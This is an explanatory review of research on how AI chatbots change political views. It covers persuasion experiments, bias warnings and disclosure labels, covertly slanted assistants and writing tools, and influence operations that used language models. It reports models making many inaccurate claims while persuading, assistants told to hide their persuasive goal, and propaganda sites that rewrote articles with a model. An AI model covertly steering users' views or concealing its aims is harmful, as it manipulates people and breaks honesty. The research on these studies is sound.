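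Length may also account for some of the progress since the earlier study, in which Claude wrote only about 260 to 280 words per conversation, less than half as many as the newer models. The instructions also differed. The older ones were to build rapport and show compassion, while half of the newer ones were simply to persuade.

On the minimum wage, the comparison with humans is even weaker, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the effect of a similar video in the earlier study, which fell from 9.7 percentage points to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points exceeds both figures, but the large adjustment makes the size of the gap uncertain.

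Claude was the most persuasive model overall in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. Anthropic trained Claude to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly" alter political views, but this evidently did not make it unpersuasive.

### Calls to action, rebuttals and hedges

Chen and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the more persuasive conversations. They had GPT-5 mini compare small batches of transcripts and propose explanations, which they reduced to ten strategies. GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. The researchers estimated how much more a participant's attitude changed, on the five-point scale, for each additional rating point.

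| Strategy | Difference in attitude change per rating point |
|---|---|
| Suggesting an action outside the chat, such as signing a petition | +0.379 |
| Citing named sources or numbers | +0.007 |
| Hedging and admitting tradeoffs | −0.117 |
| Challenging or rebutting the user | −0.334 |

The chatbots chose their strategies during the conversation, partly in response to what the user wrote, and a call to action is a natural response to a user who is already coming around. The table therefore doesn't show that asking for action and avoiding argument would make a chatbot more persuasive.

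Suppose 100 receptive users would each move one point toward the chatbot's side regardless of what it wrote, and 100 stubborn users would not move. The chatbot suggests that 80 of the receptive users and 20 of the stubborn ones sign a petition. Users who see the suggestion move 0.8 points on average, and the others move 0.2. The suggestion is associated with 0.6 points of extra change, although it had no effect on anyone's views.

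The negative figure for rebuttals could arise in the same way, because a chatbot has little to rebut until a user objects. So could the figure for hedging, if the chatbot makes concessions to people who resist. Skeptical users may also ask for proof and receive many statistics, which would hide some of the benefit of evidence. The estimates barely changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the model and the prompt, but this doesn't account for differences between users who had the same model and prompt. The researchers therefore present the figures as associations.

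Even if rebuttal puts people off, that wouldn't show that anger does, because a rebuttal can challenge the user in a measured tone, as in "Most of those jobs went to adults, not teenagers." The ratings also don't distinguish a hedge that weakens the whole case from one that admits a minor drawback before continuing the argument.

### Whether facts persuade

The near-zero figure for evidence conflicts with two prominent studies from December 2025. In one, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. One prompt was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while the others each specified an approach, such as storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, or facts and evidence.

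The prompt to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the simple prompt. The next-best prompt beat the simple one by 1.37 points. Some psychologically subtler approaches did worse than the simple prompt, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and draws out the other person's experiences.

The researchers also counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Across the prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The models and training methods that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims.

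Accuracy often fell as the models made more claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16 percent inaccurate.

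The false claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both of the December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Models may make false claims because they run out of accurate facts when asked for more and more of them.

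The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, was about candidates. In the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those usual for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, they were about 10 points, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Lin and colleagues concluded that models persuade with relevant facts and evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques.

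In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the right. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argue that gaps in models' knowledge can lead them to spread such uneven errors even when told to be truthful. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to the same summary, while voters online may not know this.

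Chen and colleagues tested the facts-and-evidence prompt, using the exact wording from Hackenburg and colleagues' study. It did not increase persuasion overall. On immigration in the first experiment, the effect was 19.6 percentage points with this prompt and 21.0 with a plain one. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.9 and 13.3 points, respectively.

The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the prompt had improved persuasion by 27 percent, as it did in the British study, the effect on immigration would have risen by nearly 6 percentage points. The difference is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a gain that large would probably have been visible.

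The choice of models explains more. With the prompt for facts, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen and colleagues report gains for Claude and Grok, but these are small compared with their margins of error, so the evidence for the GPT drop is stronger. GPT-5 made unusually many calls to action under the plain prompt, and the instruction to concentrate on facts may have displaced a tactic that worked, although the ratings can't establish that.

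The studies also measured evidence differently. A fact-checker could verify the claim "Rent takes half of a cashier's pay," but it names no source and contains hardly any numbers. A conversation full of such sentences would have a high claim count in the British study and might get a low rating from Chen and colleagues. Their near-zero figure therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from factual claims in general.

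According to Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues instead told the model not to use facts and observed the effect. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse in general, for example by leaving it with awkward or evasive answers. Removing facts also doesn't simply have the opposite effect of adding them. A chatbot that can't mention wages or prices may argue badly about the minimum wage, while one that already mentions them may gain nothing from being told to mention more.

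Facts probably do matter, then, but the instruction to use them is an unreliable way to improve a model that already does.

### Newer models against expert humans

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tests models released in 2026 and directly varies the amount of text. It had people discuss one of ten British policy questions with a human or an AI, without telling them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all were instructed to persuade with information.

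The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

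| Persuader | Effect on attitudes, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The meta-analysis's finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive therefore no longer holds for text conversations with recent models, at least when the models can write long messages. In these conversations, the AI averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

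When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They felt only about 7 points less understood by the AI, and they found it more human when it was restricted.

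The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made. Across the study's 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and because it was randomly assigned, it provides stronger evidence than the earlier correlations. However, it reduced words, claims and speed together, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims.

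The number of claims seems to explain why a model with unlimited space is more persuasive, but not everything that makes a short message effective. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, so the debaters must have gone from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made 12 and persuaded no better. The debaters may have chosen better claims or fitted them better to the discussion.

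Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

In the same study, the AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the humans did, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce its persuasive advantage. The human persuaders relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic questions in 71 percent of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts.

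Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Tone, specificity and stance

None of these experiments compares a calm and an angry version of the same argument, so the evidence on tone is indirect, though consistent. The models' messages seemed less angry than lay people's and were about as persuasive, and the newer models were more persuasive than human experts while using less emphatic language. Measured wording therefore doesn't prevent persuasion, but it is still unknown whether it helps.

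A measured tone could have a disadvantage that the experiments would miss. Chen, Kalla and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey participants read the message because they are paid to, whereas voters can scroll past. If anger attracts attention on social media, a calm post could persuade each reader just as well and still reach fewer people. In 2025, the same researchers estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought traditional methods were much easier to expand.

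The evidence mostly suggests that a lack of specifics makes the register Savoy described less persuasive. In both British studies, from 2025 and 2026, the AI was most persuasive when its conversations were dense with checkable claims. A sentence like "Together we will honor the dignity of work" contains no such claims, while the invented legislator's calm, detailed passage contains at least three: the current wage, the cashier's gain and the time employers have to prepare. At the 2025 study's average of 0.30 points per claim, those three would add about one point. This estimate is rough because the average comes from conversations, not speeches.

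The disagreement over the facts-and-evidence prompt means that messages may also persuade in other ways. None of these studies tested a speech made only of agreeable generalities. Such a speech may have some effect, but there is no reason to assume that results from detailed arguments apply to vague text.

The evidence is clearest on stance. In almost every conversation and message that changed minds, the model argued for an assigned position. The closest to an exception is the motivational interview in Argyle and colleagues' study, where the model had a goal but offered no arguments of its own. The text of its liberal and conservative interviews was hard to tell apart. The interview was often the least effective treatment. It also lacked information, so its poor results can't be attributed to the missing stance alone, but they don't support the idea that a text persuades by avoiding a position.

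The persuasive manner in these experiments is calm, detailed and one-sided. It shares only its calm with the speeches Savoy described.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would vary tone, specificity and stance independently. Two versions of each make eight combinations, and the passages on the minimum wage already cover four. The other four take some imagination to write. An angry text that takes no side, for example, would have to insult both camps: "The frauds who want a $15 minimum wage and the frauds who oppose it have never met a cashier."

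The experiment would randomly assign readers to one of the eight combinations or to an unrelated text. Each combination should come in many wordings and cover several issues, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually persuasive phrase. Half of the one-sided texts should argue for a policy and half against, because Chen and colleagues found larger effects for liberal positions than for conservative ones. All the texts should be about the same length. Independent judges would need to confirm that the angry and calm versions make the same claims, and that the versions meant to be balanced are balanced.

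The balanced texts need a different measure of success because they favor no side. An average change near zero could mean that nobody changed their views, or that supporters and opponents both moved toward the middle, so the researchers would have to report changes in the two groups separately.

This experiment could need only about 1,600 readers per version. An earlier calculation gave 14,000 per version to detect a one-point difference, but it assumed that readers answered only once and that their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points. Asking readers before and after the message removes most of that spread. The margins of error in Bai and colleagues' assault weapons experiment imply a remaining standard deviation of about 10 points, and the required number of readers is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

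The design also needs fewer readers because each person counts in all three comparisons. Half of them read a calm text, half a specific one and half a one-sided one. About 3,200 readers, or 400 per combination, could therefore detect an average effect of one point from any of these three traits. Testing whether the effects depend on each other would take more readers. If calmness helped specific texts one point more than vague ones, detecting that difference would require about four times as many.

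The researchers could also tell half of the readers that the speaker sponsors the bill. An appeal to "the dignity of work" might have no effect from a stranger but work as an argument from the sponsor. Disclosing the sponsorship could also make the appeal less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people think they are biased.

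Lasting effects would be much harder to measure. In the contest with expert humans, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained after several months. If a one-point difference between calm and angry texts faded at the same rate, about 0.15 points would be left, and detecting that would take roughly 140,000 readers.

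## Experiments on whether the speaker seems impartial and authentic

Psychologists have studied source credibility, the trust an audience places in the source of a message, since at least 1953, when Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley published *Communication and Persuasion*. People tend to discount arguments from a source they consider politically motivated. A chatbot has no voting record and its calm wording gives few hints of political allegiance, so people may discount its arguments less. Some experimenters have tested this by telling people that a chatbot is biased, and others by giving people a biased chatbot without telling them.

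### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

The most direct test is *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison. The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant rated how strongly they held one of these beliefs, from 0 to 4, discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds, and rated it again. The researchers told the model to be truthful and to use whatever arguments, tone and style would be most persuasive.

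Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- no warning
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts
- a light partisan warning that the model's training data leaned toward the other party
- a heavy partisan warning, which added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party

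Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's reelection, while Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. All of these statements were true, and with them the same chatbot could pass for an ally of either party.

Belief in the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points without a warning and 0.86 points after the heavy warning. The heavy warning therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 28 percent, with a confidence interval from 16 to 40 percent. The light warning reduced it by 23 percent. Among participants who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4 percent abandoned it entirely when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1 percent after the heavy warning.

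The general warning had almost no effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports an effect of 0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089. This rules out a loss of persuasion much larger than 0.2 points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect, but a smaller loss is still possible.

Participants who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more than unwarned participants. To measure how much participants argued, the researchers had GPT-5 mini pick the more argumentative transcript in each of about 60,000 pairs, then turned its choices into a score for every transcript. They found little sign that warned participants simply dismissed the chatbot, although their measure of dismissiveness was less reliable. Arguing back may have protected people's beliefs, or people who were not going to change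 their minds may have argued more.

The chatbot lost more than a quarter of its persuasive effect when people had just read that it was biased against their party, so perceived impartiality is part of what makes chatbots persuasive. But most of the effect remained. These estimates are rough. Between 76 and 80 percent of participants correctly recalled whether they had read about a bias and which one, so the warning probably had a larger effect on those who took it in.

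The fraction of the effect that remained after a warning may also be too high. Everyone in the study had agreed with a misconception at the start, and some people who answer carelessly will pick a milder answer the second time regardless of the conversation. Every group had the conversation, so the researchers couldn't measure this drift and subtract it. If it accounted for 0.20 points in both groups, the chatbot's effect would be 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with the heavy warning, a reduction of 34 percent.

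### Whether calm wording creates the impression

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed the chatbot's label but not its instructions, so they didn't deliberately vary how neutral its writing was. Its replies may still have differed between groups, since warned users gave it more objections to answer. The experiment shows what happens when people lose the impression that a speaker is impartial, but not what gave them that impression. It could have been the calm wording, the fact that the speaker was a machine, or the lack of a reason for suspicion.

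An experiment by Jin Woo Kim, which DiGiuseppe and Robison discuss, comes closer to testing tone. Information about the Affordable Care Act moved opinion by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions but only 3 in "hostile" ones. The hostile version combined uncivil wording with a step that strengthened participants' party identities, so either could have caused the smaller effect.

A polite tone may also hide disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them, but they were worse at recognizing disagreement. The researchers suggest that the chatbots' respectful tone made disagreement less obvious. Participants had the most trouble when the chatbot was presented as being on their own political side. If the chatbots were equally respectful throughout, tone can't explain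 that difference, and people may have expected an ally to agree.

A chatbot's usual manner also doesn't seem fair to everyone. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people evaluated answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, although the lean varied by issue. Readers can approve of an answer for reasons other than fairness, but the result is consistent with DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. Among participants in that study who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

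### Answers in a politician's name

A speaker can seem authentic without seeming impartial. On the BBC program *Question Time*, politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience, and nobody expects a party's representative to be neutral. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues took 520 answers by 112 panelists from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021 and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions as if it were each panelist. They gave the model the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article and told it to write about 200 words in a conversational tone.

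In June 2024, 948 British adults rated real and generated answers without knowing that a model had written some of them. They preferred the generated ones on every measure. In the table, 0 means no preference and 1 means every difference favored the generated answer.

| What readers saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Real and generated answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
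| One answer with the speaker's biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

The advantage in authenticity is modest when readers have something to compare the answer with. But when the researchers attached a real answer to a randomly chosen public figure, readers found it clearly less authentic than either the real or the generated answer under the right name, so they weren't simply believing whatever they read.

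The comparison favors the model because the panelists were speaking live and under pressure, so a fairer test would use prepared speeches. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, suggests that readers may have preferred the generated text because it resembled an edited press release. That probably explains much of the gap in coherence. The gap in relevance may be partly due to the prompt, which twice told the model to answer only the question. The gap in authenticity is harder to explain by the resemblance to a press release, since readers knew that the answers came from a debate program, where a press release should sound out of place. Perhaps readers know most public figures only by party and profession, which is roughly what a Wikipedia paragraph contains.

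Readers judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from the real ones. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these pairs and found that the two answers took different positions in 13. If that rate holds for the rest, about one in eight of all generated answers took a different position from the real one. In another 14 pairs, only the model addressed the question, and in 2 only the panelist did. The model therefore avoided questions less often than the politicians and other guests did, which is hard to reconcile with Savoy's description of a writer that avoids taking positions.

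The generated answers had a recognizable style, with many more nouns made from verbs and adjectives than the real answers and almost no phrases like "I think". Readers either didn't notice these differences or didn't mind them. But the researchers never told the model to attribute a false position to a panelist, so the study doesn't show whether readers would accept a deliberate distortion as easily.

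AI assistance can also make people seem more trustworthy when they write under their own names. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI found the AI-assisted writers more competent and more positive, but also more opinionated. In a further test, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more, so writers evidently don't have to seem neutral to be trusted.

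### Slanted assistants that seem balanced

Some researchers have built assistants with a hidden political slant, including one kind that finishes the user's sentences. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some received suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favor one side. When one participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested, in a calm tone, that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

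Participants who saw biased AI autocomplete suggestions moved almost half a point toward the model's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most participants in an earlier experiment also missed the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

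*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. This means a writer can reject every weak argument for one side without seeing a strong argument for the other.

Chatbots with a hidden slant have also shifted people's political decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

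The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations. The conservative version wrote about "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one about "a more equitable society". Both phrases are general and agreeable, but they support different budgets.

Of the participants who used a slanted chatbot, 54 percent thought it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing a bias doesn't protect people from it, because the groups were small and people who notice a bias may differ in other ways from people who don't. The 54 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many users of the neutral chatbot thought it was biased.

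The neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions in a political test, yet it moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on two little-known subjects, multifamily housing and a law on wildlife trade. A model that takes no stance can still make readers more favorable to one side, if only because they learn what a policy is for.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

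These tests presented people with a political subject and measured the effect within minutes. In ordinary use, a hidden persuader has to wait for the subject to come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for tasks of their own choosing. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

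Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect only just distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

Much of the difference arose because 40 percent of the people with the slanted assistant never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The estimated effect on those who did receive its arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. It devoted a median of 54 words per conversation to the subject, compared with 212 in the open condition, which left little room to argue for the policy.

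Users noticed the slant only slightly, rating the slanted assistant 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the unmodified one. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but their trust in it and their actual use stayed about the same. The chat that openly argued for a position changed far more minds, even though users rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about autumn.

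Another part of the experiment suggests that hidden slant can persuade when it concerns the subject users are discussing. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present social media favorably to a random half and to give the other half the pros and cons. The favorable version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations more, about five times the effect of the remarks on basic income, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This fits the results for writing assistants and partisan chatbots, whose users were also working on the slanted subject.

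Such opportunities are rare outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. They also studied only one subject, on which views should be easy to change, and their participants knew they were in a study. A company could presumably have more influence by slanting answers on many subjects at once, but outsiders would have more chances to notice.

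### What labels and warnings recover

Many rules on AI require disclosure that the speaker is an AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that approach on 1,500 British adults just before the rule took effect. A chatbot argued for a policy, and the researchers varied what participants saw around it on the screen.

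Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98 percent in every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Participants in this group counterargued more, like the warned users in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, and favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

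A general warning about chatbots can make them less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate and that the answers may favor one side. The warning reduced attitude change by 48 percent on average. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, and trust in AI did not fall significantly.

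The 48 percent figure is an average of percentages across topics on which the chatbots had very different effects. In points, the warning reduced attitude change by about 2.1, from an average of about 8.4 without a warning, or roughly a quarter. So it is clearer that the warning reduced persuasion than by how much.

| What people learned | Study | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | none detected |
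| AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it | DiGiuseppe and Robison | none detected |
| This chatbot leans toward the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% to −28% |
| People can prompt chatbots to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | −48% |
| This chatbot has instructions to persuade, and here they are | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | about −50% |

The disclosures that worked gave people a reason to suspect a motive or a side, while the general warning that failed described bias as a flaw that developers were trying to fix. This fits an older theory that people resist persuasion more when they recognize it, although the experiments also differed in their models and subjects.

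Writing assistants are an exception. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the biased suggestions, told Scientific American that they had warned people about the bias both before and after the task and that "nothing helped". A warned user can argue back in a conversation, but someone writing a paragraph has no opponent to answer and may experience the suggestion as their own thought. None of these studies tested that explanation.

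Concealment helps a persuader who already has someone's attention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was about twice as persuasive when people didn't know its instructions. Avoiding a partisan label had a smaller effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the unlabeled chatbot changed beliefs about 40 percent more than the one with the heavy warning. Both gains came from hiding a motive or an allegiance, and no experiment here shows that calm wording alone would produce them.

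Disclosure can remove much of that advantage in a conversation, but only if whoever deploys the chatbot discloses honestly. A campaign might do so if the law required it, but the operator of a network of fake accounts will not, so the remaining defenses are general warnings from others and outside checks on what the accounts post. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't extend to social media feeds, where readers often don't know who or what wrote a post. Those readers might learn more from an "AI-generated" label than people who had opened a chat window did.

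## Generated text in documented influence operations

People who run covert campaigns need text that seems to come from someone else. Investigators have found them using language models mainly to write news-like articles, which gain credibility by appearing to come from a newspaper or scholar, and short comments or posts that aggravate existing disputes. A neutral register should suit the articles better than the comments, but the documented cases only partly follow that pattern.

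### An early experiment with real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. Each of the 8,221 American participants read articles on two of the six subjects. For comparison, they also rated the main claims of the four articles they had not read.

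| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker improved the input | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of those improved articles on each subject | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates GPT-3's performance. The researchers chose the "best" articles by how many readers agreed with them, so the selection partly reflected luck, and a propagandist would have to choose without seeing those results.

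A gain of 19 percentage points is large compared with the few points that messages on familiar policies usually achieve. But most of these claims were about matters few Americans would know about, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico, so readers with no earlier opinion had only the article to rely on. The original propaganda also nearly doubled agreement even though only 38.7 percent of readers found it trustworthy.

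### DC Weekly before and after a language model

*Generative propaganda*, by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), examines an operation that switched to a language model partway through. The operation's site, DC Weekly, looked like a Washington news site, but its journalists were fictional and it belonged to a Russian campaign that passed false stories about Ukraine to American readers. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

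Until September 2023, the site copied its articles, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On September 20 it began publishing rewritten articles, and a note left in one of them that day named GPT-3 as the author. Wack and colleagues had collected the site's archive before the BBC exposed the operation that December, so they could compare 22,889 articles from the months before and after the change.

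Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline because the site had slowed in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain. They can't rule out that the operators also hired staff or changed something else in September.

The evidence on range of topics is harder to read. A program treated each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of each mixture:

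H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when the researchers assumed more or fewer topics.

But this average measures the mix of topics within each article, not the range of topics across the site. A site with 50 articles purely about crime and 50 purely about Ukraine would score 0, while one with 100 articles about crime in Ukraine would score 0.69. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened. It had relied on a few fiercely partisan outlets, but with a model to rewrite and translate articles, it could also use Fox News and a range of Russian state media. The site also put more emphasis on guns and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score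 for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The wars in Ukraine and Israel did not explain all of this increase.

Wack and colleagues showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults to see whether readers noticed a drop in quality after the switch. Ten articles came from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.036, so any loss of credibility for these articles was probably small. With only ten articles from each period, one unusually convincing piece could have shifted the result.

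DC Weekly's register was neutral only in its format. Notes that the model left in the published text show that the operators wanted a slant. According to one note, the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government", and according to another, the article favors Republicans and shows Democrats in a bad light. The operators used the model to add partisanship to sources that lacked it. Other text on the site was bland and evasive. One article called Russia's invasion a "series of clashes between the two neighboring countries", a calm description that favors Russia by blaming nobody.

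Wack and colleagues think the generated articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that a story about yachts would seem to come from a real newspaper. They were probably not meant to persuade anyone by themselves. Articles used this way have to be plausible and recent, but few people need to read them to the end.

### Borrowed names and borrowed newspapers

Other operators placed articles in real newspapers instead of creating fake ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who generated long commentaries on African politics. News sites in several African countries published such pieces, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in Norway's research database. His photograph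 matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

The commentaries typically praised Russia and criticized Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One argued that the president of Angola deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user stated that this article was meant to antagonize President Trump's team, although praise for a peacemaker is usually agreeable. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell" after the article.

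Besides copied scholarship, the supposed Israeli institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and Western countries look bad. A ranking contains no emotional language, so it can convey a political judgment without a tone that might put off readers or trigger a filter.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake local news outlets, the report's most elaborate example of borrowed credibility. The network published 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, and these typically supported the government's position. On one day in September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network.

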